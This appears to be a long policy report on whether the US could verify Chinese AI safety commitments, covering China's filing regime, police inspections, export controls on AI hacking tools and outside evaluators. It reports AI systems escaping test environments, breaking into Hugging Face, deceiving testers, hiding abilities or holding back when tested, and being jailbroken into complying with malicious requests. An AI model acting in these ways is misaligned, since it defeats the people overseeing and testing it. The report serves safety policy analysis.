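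In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also fit poorly with a US–China agreement. If an American company slightly exceeded an agreed limit, officials might be unable to prove an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

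A treaty is easier to leave than to join, even though it sounds like the most solid kind of promise. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the American defence treaty with Taiwan, as Beijing wanted. Members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court let his decision stand. A treaty may also need a separate statute before it binds companies at home.

Even a statute depends on a president willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his officials, including Bessent, negotiated with Beijing over a sale. The delay suited the Chinese government, which has now seen an American president set aside a law that Congress passed with large majorities.

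## China's registration, inspection and removal of AI products

US officials usually see a new model before its release only if the developer agrees. In China, a company generally has to go through the authorities to offer the public an AI service that generates text, images or other content. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by seven agencies, set the basic rules. They give officials a standing right to ask how a provider trained its model, which has no federal equivalent in the United States. But Chinese officials have used their powers mostly to control what chatbots tell people, while a foreign government would want to know whether a model can attack a power grid or escape from its developer.

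### Filing a public service

The main pre-launch duties apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a test that regulators first wrote for forums and chat rooms. According to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a service is more likely to meet the test if it is open to anyone and users can publish or share its output.

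If the company offers its own model, it then files the service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which passes the filing to the national office, according to Guangzhou's official guide to filing and registration. If it builds an application on a model that someone else has already filed, it only has to register the application locally. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

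These totals don't show how many models or AI companies China has, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) points out. Very few of the entries can be frontier models. Mercedes and Volvo, for example, have each put an in-car or customer assistant through the process, and both assistants run on models from the Chinese company ByteDance.

The company carries out the security assessment itself and generally has to submit the report before launch. A national standard sets out what to check. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, says the final version of the standard has much more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

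An earlier TC260 document, from 2024, shows roughly what the tests involve. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including subversion, discrimination and theft of business secrets. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones.

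A pass mark of 90 per cent may be reasonable for rude or politically awkward answers, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a pathogen, where one good answer could be enough to cause harm. A test of this size would also probably miss rare behaviour. If a model tried to get around its restrictions once in every 10,000 tasks, a 1,000-task test would have less than a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

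The process used to be slower. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023 companies held models back for three to six months while regulators worked through the first approvals, which were essentially licences. He says filing has since become more like registration, though it is still burdensome, and companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. In September and October 2026 the CAC completed 133 filings, an average of more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but at that pace officials probably rely heavily on what the companies tell them.

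### Powers after launch

The provider of a running service must stop illegal output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service to break the law, and keep the records. Separate rules set deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Applications must display the name and number of the filed model they use, so a foreign embassy could use a phone to check whether a popular chatbot is on the register.

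A foreign verifier would most want the powers in Article 19. When regulators inspect a provider, it must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and it must give technical help. Inspectors must keep business and state secrets confidential. This should make companies less afraid of inspections, but it also means an inspector who found something alarming couldn't simply tell a foreign government.

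If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Other laws add fines and criminal penalties. A suspension would end public access to a model, but the Interim Measures don't require the company to delete the model or stop training it.

The filing can also go out of date and then describes an earlier version of the service. In the two months to the end of October, the CAC recorded a change to the filed details of only one service. AI companies update their models frequently, so either most updates don't require a change to the filing or companies aren't reporting them.

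### Models that stay inside the company

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that a tool for a company's own staff generally falls outside the rules, although laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply. The rules don't define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover services sold only to other businesses. Some lawyers think a closed service for a few named clients is exempt, while others think the exemption doesn't extend to a standard product available to any business.

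The exemption covers the period when a laboratory knows least about its model. A Chinese company would not have had to file anything to train and test a model like the OpenAI one that got onto the internet in September, or to use it indefinitely in its own research.

Poe Zhao, an analyst who writes about Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the duties on training data fall on companies that serve the public, but that they let regulators examine how the underlying model was trained. Most leading Chinese developers run public services, so officials can already use these duties to examine their models. It is less clear whether officials could use them to examine an unreleased successor.

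In practice, a Chinese company is unlikely to cite its Article 2 exemption to refuse a regulator's questions. ChinaTalk reports that developers regularly talk informally with regulators. But officials have to know what to ask about, and a foreign government can't rely on unrecorded conversations.

### The risks in Framework 3.0

Chinese officials know about the dangers that the filing tests leave out. On 14 September 2026, TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's supervision. Zhao says the framework warns of models that improve themselves, deceive their testers and break out of test environments, and that it asks developers to check safety during training. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), it also warns of models that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation and hide what they can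 do. The framework has a separate scheme for AI agents, covering them from design to shutdown.

All of this is guidance, so regulators can't suspend a service just because its developer ignored the framework, and no independent evaluator has a right to observe a model in training. Zhao compares this with Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators continuing access inside laboratories, but that isn't binding either. The two countries are closer on this point than their reputations suggest, since both have described the danger and neither requires developers to test for it under national law.

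The framework could still become binding in stages. The filing test began as a technical document from TC260, and a version of it became a national standard a year later. If TC260 added deception or escape to that standard, companies would probably have to test for them to get a filing number. Foreign governments could easily see such a change, because China publishes its standards.

### What the 2026 campaign removed

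The CAC acted against 14,000 AI products in the spring and early summer of 2026. Global Times (2026) reported that the authorities had removed them. But the CAC's own statement, carried in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), uses *chuzhi*, which means "dealt with" and can cover milder measures than removal. The CAC gave no breakdown, so the number that went offline is unknown.

The products were websites, apps and agents. They outnumbered the 2,200 services and applications on the registers at the end of October by more than six to one, so most can't have been filed services. Many were probably small chatbots that users had set up on a larger company's platform. In a similar campaign the year before, platforms in Shanghai alone took down more than 2,700 such agents, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

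HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* reports that the CAC announced its targets at the start of the campaign. The first phase dealt with unfiled models, weak content filters, unsafe or poisoned training data, missing labels on AI-generated content, illegal uses such as unauthorised face-swapping, and careless management of open-source models. The last of these is closest to foreign governments' concerns, but the only open-source items in the CAC's results are nine datasets.

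The second phase targeted content. By early September the CAC had dealt with more than 2,400 further websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Its examples include absurd AI remakes of classic novels, invented disaster footage, celebrities' faces on vulgar dance videos, and chatbots with sexual content that could harm children. Officials blanked out part of each name, so the cases are hard for an outsider to check.

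Neither statement reports the withdrawal of a frontier model for any reason. The closest example is the developer MiniMax blocking people who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its AI, but there the company was restricting its own users. The public record contains no Chinese counterpart to Lutnick's letter, though regulators may have stopped a model privately before release, and outsiders might never hear of it. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, said in July that Trump's move against Fable was the first government action with a real global effect on a model provider, and that China's approach had so far been "live and let live". Sheehan objected that the delays of 2023 had been a real burden, but he didn't name a withdrawn model.

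### What the police found

On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of inspections of filed and registered AI services. More than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of their training data, Global Times (2026) reported. At one leading developer, outside suppliers chose and trained the data labellers without the developer's knowledge. More than 200 services had not complied with the national scheme that grades computer systems by importance and sets security requirements for each grade.

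The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) gives the fullest account. Inspectors found that some services had weak passwords or let unauthorised users reach the model. Others could be tricked into revealing personal data and access keys. The police wrote that most operators had put their resources into making the model "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over its output and how data was moved and used. They added that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety.

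The police's point about "verifiable control" was that companies couldn't show where data had gone or what people did with a model's answers. They reported nothing on whether a model might deceive its developer, so foreign readers could easily read too much into the phrase. Still, an intruder who can use a powerful model without permission can do harm even if the model never misbehaves.

The police did not say how many companies they had inspected or how they chose them, and they named no company and announced no penalties. Without the number inspected, the other figures are hard to interpret. The 200 failures would be one in eleven if the police had inspected all 2,200 services and applications on the registers, but half if they had inspected 400. Selection matters as much, because inspectors who follow up complaints will find more faults than those who pick at random. The 60 per cent also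 combines very different problems, so a company with poor paperwork on its labellers may count the same as one that used stolen data.

The inspections seem to have involved more than paperwork. The police acted under new rules on cyberspace inspections, and the ministry's draft of those rules lets officers visit companies, scan systems for weaknesses and, at city level or above, try to break into them. The draft requires officers to tell a company the time and scope of content-filter tests and break-in attempts beforehand. This notice protects a running service from disruption, but a company could also use it to make its systems look better before the test. The police do want lasting records, though, and warned that if a company can't prove it carried out a safety policy, inspectors may use that policy as evidence against it.

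### How much the companies publish

A foreign government that can't join an inspection has to rely on what developers release. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reviewed 857 models that nine large Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models, about 1 per cent, had results available by launch.

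The study's definitions are strict. According to Arab48's account, a result had to be a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, ways around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A statement that the company had tested the model didn't count. SemiAnalysis also didn't apply a result for one model to other sizes and versions of it, so a company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10 per cent. The 857 also include 116 research models and many releases from years when fewer people expected such results. The percentage might be higher if the study counted only the leading model in each family since 2025.

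SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these figures and stressed that a missing result doesn't prove nobody ran a test. DeepSeek, for instance, says it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses. This may be true, but readers can't connect the statement to any particular model. The filing system does little to help them, because the assessment reports go to the regulator and the public list gives only each service's name and number.

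### Several regulators and no national tester

A foreign official who wanted an answer about a Chinese model would first have to work out whom to ask.

| Body | Main role in AI | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Handles filings and runs removal campaigns | Strong |
| Ministry of Public Security | Inspects security and data, investigates crime | Strong |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Regulates and promotes the industry | Strong in its own field |
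| TC260 | Writes standards and guidance | None of its own |
| CnAISDA | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Apparently none |

The first three overlap. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian (2026), who work at a research institute of the police ministry, argue that the three bodies' duties on AI content are blurred, which weakens supervision. They want clearer boundaries and a system for sharing information. They belong to one of the competing ministries, but the events of 2026 support their argument. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the industry ministry began work in July on its own safety benchmark. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as TC260's list. Its six headings include content, fairness and privacy, but not dangerous capabilities.

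The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and others. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions. Its well-connected members include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. But as of mid-2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. Singer and colleagues think this suited the government, which could join the international discussion without choosing among rival institutes or imposing binding safety rules on its developers.

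An American delegation would need both CnAISDA and the CAC at the talks. CnAISDA's staff understand the risks that worry American safety researchers and are already known to many foreign experts, but they can't order Moonshot or DeepSeek to hand over anything. The CAC has that power, though its staff have spent three years learning to test for forbidden content.

### What a foreign government could rely on

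China's system would be most useful for a promise about public services inside China. If Beijing agreed to keep a certain kind of chatbot from its own public, it could legally suspend any that broke the rule. It has already acted against thousands of products in a few months. Foreigners could check the result by trying to use the service, so the chance of detection (p in the compliance condition) would be high.

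A filing number would be weak evidence of compliance with a promise about what a model can do. Suppose one in ten new models could give serious help to a hacker. If the filing test doesn't check for that ability, about one in ten filed models will have it too, so a foreign government learns nothing about the danger from a filing number. Models that never leave the company may not even have a number.

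China also has few people who could expose the government if it failed to enforce its own rules. A Chinese journalist or judge who tried to show that the CAC had ignored a dangerous model would be taking a serious risk. Almost everything known about enforcement in 2026 comes from the agencies that carry it out.

The police notice is a partial exception. The police embarrassed the companies and, less directly, the CAC by announcing that many filed services had serious faults and that filing proves nothing about safety. Competition between ministries can bring out facts that neither would publish about itself. But both answer to the same Party leadership, which could end the dispute at any time. It would have good reason to do so if the facts concerned a breach of an agreement with the United States.

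The CAC could add more information to the public register with little effort. Every filed service already has a number, and the CAC could also list whether anyone has tested the model for the dangers in Framework 3.0, who tested it and when. If the company also publishes the model's weights, American testers could repeat the test on their own machines and compare the results.

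## China's limits on hacking ability and open release

China's filing test reveals little about whether a model can break into computers. In the second half of 2026, officials and companies began to address that ability more directly. The government turned to export law, as the US Commerce Department had done against Anthropic in June, and several companies changed how they trained or released their models.

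### From private meetings to a public draft

Around June, China's Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The Straits Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that the talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released. Officials also considered making the theft or leak of a company's AI technology an offence under national security law. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Their proposal would have barred the most sensitive frontier models from public release or kept them inside China.

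The government's eventual proposal was milder. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a plan to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. By Jincheng Tongda & Neal's count, the ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. IT之家 reported that the public had until 15 November to comment. As of early December, the ministries do not appear to have published a final version.

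One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters must now register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer any listed technology abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say this includes licensing a model's weights to a foreign user. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and suggests that the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract. This may be aimed at companies that publish their weights, but they have to judge for themselves whether it applies.

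### What the draft would ban and license

The ban most relevant to safety covers AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection. It would apply to tools that meet set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). AI that helps people find software weaknesses would need a licence, probably because both defenders and attackers use it.

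Companies would also need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a leading model. A model counts as leading if it meets any of three tests.

- Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much.
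- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

Under the last test, a company could need a licence because its model was one of the ten safest in the world. That is odd for a safety rule, but it makes sense if the aim is to keep control of whatever Chinese companies do best.

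The licence requirement would also not normally stop a release. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and companies that wanted to publish a restricted model's weights could get an automatic licence. In answers to reporters reproduced by IT之家, the ministry said that such exports could basically go ahead once the company had reported them. The draft would therefore give officials notice of a release and a record of who made it, and they could presumably make the licences harder to get later.

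AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreigners could also keep using restricted models through an app or a programming interface. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though the licence could be automatic if the company owned the servers. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, barred foreigners from using models whose weights had never left the company.

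Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones, so a company that published a model covered by the malicious-code ban would break the rule. But the exemption for public technology applies to every AI item on the list, so once the weights were public, the controls would apparently no longer stop anyone else from passing them on.

### What the companies chose to do

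Z.ai acted in August, before the draft appeared. It reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's coverage for Bloomberg. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training. It had put the weights on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. On 16 November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, but promised to publish smaller versions of the series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

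| Step | Date (2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before export | 16 October | Ordered by the state, in force |
| Export ban on some AI hacking tools | 16 October | Proposed by the state |
| Export licences for leading models | 16 October | Proposed by the state |
| Warnings before the release of GLM-5.3 | August | Company's choice |
| Less hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Company's choice |
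| Less hacking ability in Hy4 | Early November | Company's choice |
| No weights for Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Company's choice |

"Company's choice" here means that no published order required the step. Officials may have asked for some of these steps in private.

Ding and Anderson present the November releases as a response to the draft, but the timing makes this doubtful in Moonshot's case. Moonshot announced its model only eight days after the draft appeared, and retraining such a large model would normally take longer. The company had probably decided earlier to filter the data. It may have known about the draft in advance, since the Commerce Ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing it.

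Moonshot also had commercial reasons to look careful. Its previous model had left a British test environment, American agencies had accused it of distillation, and it was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

Alibaba's decision is easier to explain, because it would probably have kept Qwen4-Max closed without any pressure from the government. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the company's move away from open weights to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, more than a year before the draft, and finds that it kept every frontier release closed from then until at least April 2026. Alibaba wants $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, and customers who can download its best model have less reason to pay to use it. Thorbecke's *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* makes the same point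 about Chinese developers generally, saying that publishing a model brings prestige but doesn't pay for training it.

### How to test Moonshot's claim

Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro on finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the precautions, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In other words, the filtered model failed twice as often. That may sound like a lot, but attackers can usually try again. If each attempt were independent, a model that succeeded 81 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in two tries about 96 per cent of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks will defeat the model every time.)

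Because the weights are public, a foreign government can check the claim without Moonshot's help. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which is far too much for a home computer but manageable for a government laboratory.

Testers could give K3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Kimi K3, the same hacking tasks with the same tools and time limits. This would show whether the new model is more dangerous, but not whether Moonshot filtered the data. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro still beats K3 at hacking, and the new model would probably have done so without any filtering. To reproduce the company's comparison, testers would need the unfiltered version, which isn't public.

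Testers could get round this by predicting K3.1 Pro's hacking score from its coding ability, because models that program well also tend to hack well. They could measure both abilities in a dozen other open-weight models and estimate the normal hacking score for a model that codes as well as K3.1 Pro. If that score were about 90 and K3.1 Pro got 81, Moonshot's account would look plausible. They would need a few hundred tasks, since a nine-point gap on 50 tasks could easily be due to chance.

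The most useful test is to try to restore the missing ability. Testers would train K3.1 Pro further on hacking exercises and record how much data and computing it took to reach 90 per cent. If a few days of cheap training were enough, a criminal group could do the same, and the filtering would have added little safety. But a quick recovery wouldn't prove that Moonshot had lied, because a model that programs well may learn hacking quickly even if its original training data contained very little of it.

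Developers can run this kind of test themselves before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model to be as good as they could make it at hacking and at biological threats. The model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. Moonshot could make its claim much more convincing by publishing a similar test of K3.1 Pro.

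Some evidence suggests that the effects of filtering training data can last. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Quentin Anthony and colleagues trained small models from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. Moonshot's filtering was probably less thorough. China Daily reports that the company built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and removed the data from only parts of the process. Filtering at that stage can't erase what K3 had already learned. Moonshot also kept general programming data, and programming is much closer to hacking than ordinary biology is to making a biological weapon.

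A high score on any of these tests would show that the model can hack. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused the tasks or detected the test and held back, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and act by itself (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). A model that failed a test could therefore pass it later if someone builds better software. A score that stays low after a serious attempt to retrain the model is better evidence, but it shows only that the ability is hard to restore with that much effort.

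Moonshot's promise is narrow, even if the company keeps it. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier advances whenever another developer releases a model that is better at hacking, so Moonshot could publish a more dangerous model every few months without breaking its promise.

### What closing a model hides

Publishing a model's weights lets a rival government test it, which is close to having an inspection right without negotiating one. The US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The most secure one complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the study.

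The British government's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3. Ding and Anderson report that the model got out of its test environment but did not try to break into other companies' websites. The researchers still said the test showed that the model lacked cybersecurity controls.

Chinese officials have no comparable access to the best American models. Mythos went only to trusted partners, and the leading American developers don't offer their services in China. A Chinese tester with a foreign account could query a public model such as Fable, but couldn't retrain it or remove its safeguards. Anyone in China can download the few models whose weights OpenAI has published, but those are much weaker than its best.

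The same openness helps criminals. In October CrowdStrike researchers said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. If DeepSeek had offered the model only as a service, it could have tried to block those users.

Open release also helps defenders. Hall reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

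Closing a model avoids these problems but creates others. Alibaba can suspend a Qwen4-Max customer who tries to write a virus, but American testers would also have to use the model as customers. Alibaba could watch what they asked, cut them off, or change the model after they finished testing. If the model refused to write an attack, they couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability or had a restriction that Alibaba could remove. Testing the smaller Qwen models that Alibaba plans to release would reveal little about what Qwen4-Max can do, since smaller models are usually less capable.

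Open weights raise p, the chance of detection in the compliance condition, for a promise about what released models can do. But by the time an American tester finds a forbidden ability, thousands of people may have downloaded the weights. If the model were closed, the Chinese government could still order the company to withdraw it, but American testers might not find the ability at all.

Z.ai eased the problem a little by warning organisations before it published GLM-5.3. This gave them time to repair the weaknesses it had found, and outsiders could still examine the model afterwards. The approach works best when the weaknesses are few and easy to fix. If a model could find new ones in almost any software, there would be too many organisations to warn.

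### Why Beijing might want the limits

China may have several reasons for this policy, and those reasons will affect how long it lasts. The Commerce Ministry's stated reason is safety. A spokesperson said that non-state actors could use malicious-code technology to threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A month earlier, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) had already warned that AI was making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. The biomedical part of the draft would also ban exporting techniques for making microbes more dangerous, which is easy to explain as a safety measure.

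Most of the list is harder to explain that way. It includes methods for making solar cells, designs for memory chips and software for translating China's minority languages. The ministry also said it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. That rule fits protecting a lead better than preventing harm, because a hacking tool can still do damage after a rival has built a better one.

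A commentary in HK01 that is friendly to Beijing says the new list treats these technologies as strategic assets and gives China bargaining chips to match US semiconductor controls. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026) that the proposal was more than a routine update. He thinks Beijing is signalling that it won't be passive just because relations with the West have become steadier. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

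Beijing has used export controls in negotiations before. In 2020 it added certain algorithms to the same catalogue after Trump threatened to ban TikTok, so any sale of the app needed Chinese approval. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The AI draft came out between two summits, about a month before the one in Shenzhen, so it could serve the same purpose. But these two cases don't prove that officials wrote the AI draft to trade it away.

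Officials in Beijing may also distinguish less sharply between safety and strategy than observers abroad assume. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. An official who thinks this way could support the whole list without deciding whether safety or strategy came first.

So how much should the draft change an American official's mind? Suppose the official starts out thinking it equally likely that the Chinese government is mainly concerned with safety or purely strategic. A safety-minded government would propose limits like these with a probability of, say, 0.9, and a strategic one with a probability of 0.8. The probability that the government is safety-minded is then:

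(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The official's belief rises from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. The figures are invented, but the change will be similarly small whenever both kinds of government would probably do the same thing. The companies' decisions are even weaker evidence, because they may have had nothing to do with the government's motives.

A costly signal of concern for safety would be better evidence. One example is a limit on dangerous hacking tools inside China. The draft controls only exports, so a Chinese company could still build a banned tool and sell it to customers at home. Another is the treatment of software weaknesses. Under rules in force since 2021, companies must report weaknesses in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and people who find undisclosed weaknesses may not give them to foreigners other than the product's maker. If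 Beijing encouraged its AI companies to warn foreign makers promptly whenever a model found a serious flaw, it would be giving up potential weapons. (American intelligence agencies also keep some of the flaws they find.)

Suppose a safety-minded government would take a step of this kind with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.1. If Beijing took the step, the official's belief that Beijing is safety-minded would rise from 53 per cent to about 87 per cent. If Beijing had a clear opportunity and did nothing, that belief would fall to about 33 per cent.

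China's response to a serious accident would be a less reliable test of its motives. The Trivium China Podcast suggests that a major security incident is the only thing that could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases. If a Chinese model helped shut down a foreign hospital, a safety-minded government would tighten the rules, but a strategic one might do the same to protect the reputation of Chinese technology or avoid sanctions.

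The final catalogue may be more informative. If the ministries drop the top-ten test and require a real review before anyone publishes a model that is good at hacking, safety will look like the better explanation. If they keep the test and continue to approve open releases automatically, the strategic explanation will look stronger. If they suspend the whole list in exchange for American chips, it will be hard to argue that they considered the hacking controls essential to safety.

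## Parallel national rules and shared safety tests

American officials may never learn why Beijing wants to limit AI hacking tools, but that matters less if each government has its own reasons for making its companies careful. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a policy based on this idea in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) and calls it "AI safety in parallel".

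### Safety without a deal

Under Sheehan's proposal, each country would regulate its own companies for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also warn each other about new threats and share methods for detecting dangerous AI abilities. They could do this through the official dialogue or, on less sensitive matters, through unofficial talks between experts. Sheehan thinks a binding agreement with strong enforcement is probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus.

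Parallel national rules avoid most of the verification problem, because a government that has promised nothing can't secretly break its word. They cover the cases in the compliance condition where cheating brings no gain (G is zero or less). For example, neither government wants its own citizens to build a pathogen with a chatbot's help, so each has a reason to prevent that even if no one is watching.

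The harder cases are those where a precaution puts a country at a disadvantage. If a thorough test delays a model by three months, and the rival may be skipping the test, a government could decide that its security requires skipping it too. Sheehan hopes that regular talks would weaken this fear. He argues that Americans can't take a Chinese official's word that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but that they can often tell in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about it. Such a conversation is evidence of what the other side understands, but not of what it does. If a delegation can't describe its country's tests, the country probably isn't running good ones, but even a delegation that describes them well may still have orders not to use them.

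Someone would therefore have to check how well each country enforces its own rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, leaves that problem to future work, along with how to respond to a detected violation.

Governments already do something similar for money laundering. The United States and China both belong to the Financial Action Task Force, which sends outside experts to review its members' laws and enforcement. Its reviews of the United States in 2016 and China in 2019 found that officials knew too little about who really owned companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 to close the American gap, but in 2025 the Treasury under Bessent exempted American companies from it. Foreign reviewers can evidently learn a lot about domestic enforcement, but they can't make a country keep its improvements. They also work mostly from laws, interviews and statistics,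 which governments share more readily than records of how a company trained a model.

### Brakes and resident evaluators

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the task force's risk group, wants the two governments to go further. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that restraint is rational for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is also holding back. She proposes that the governments agree in advance on warning signs. If the signs showed a model approaching a dangerous ability faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before the model reached that ability.

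Her possible signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking skills. She also lists unusual jumps in computing and practices that make it harder for people to see what models are doing.

An outsider might notice a jump in computing, but the other signs would mostly appear in a company's internal records. Those signs are also matters of degree. A developer whose models do 30 per cent of its research could call that a warning sign, but one that wanted to continue would call it ordinary progress. The two governments would need numerical thresholds, and each threshold would give companies a reason to report figures just below it.

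Independent evaluators inside the company could supply better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of them ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, promised to grant this access without waiting for competitors.

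In October Anthropic let in six people from METR, an outside evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute the removals.

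Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish criticism.

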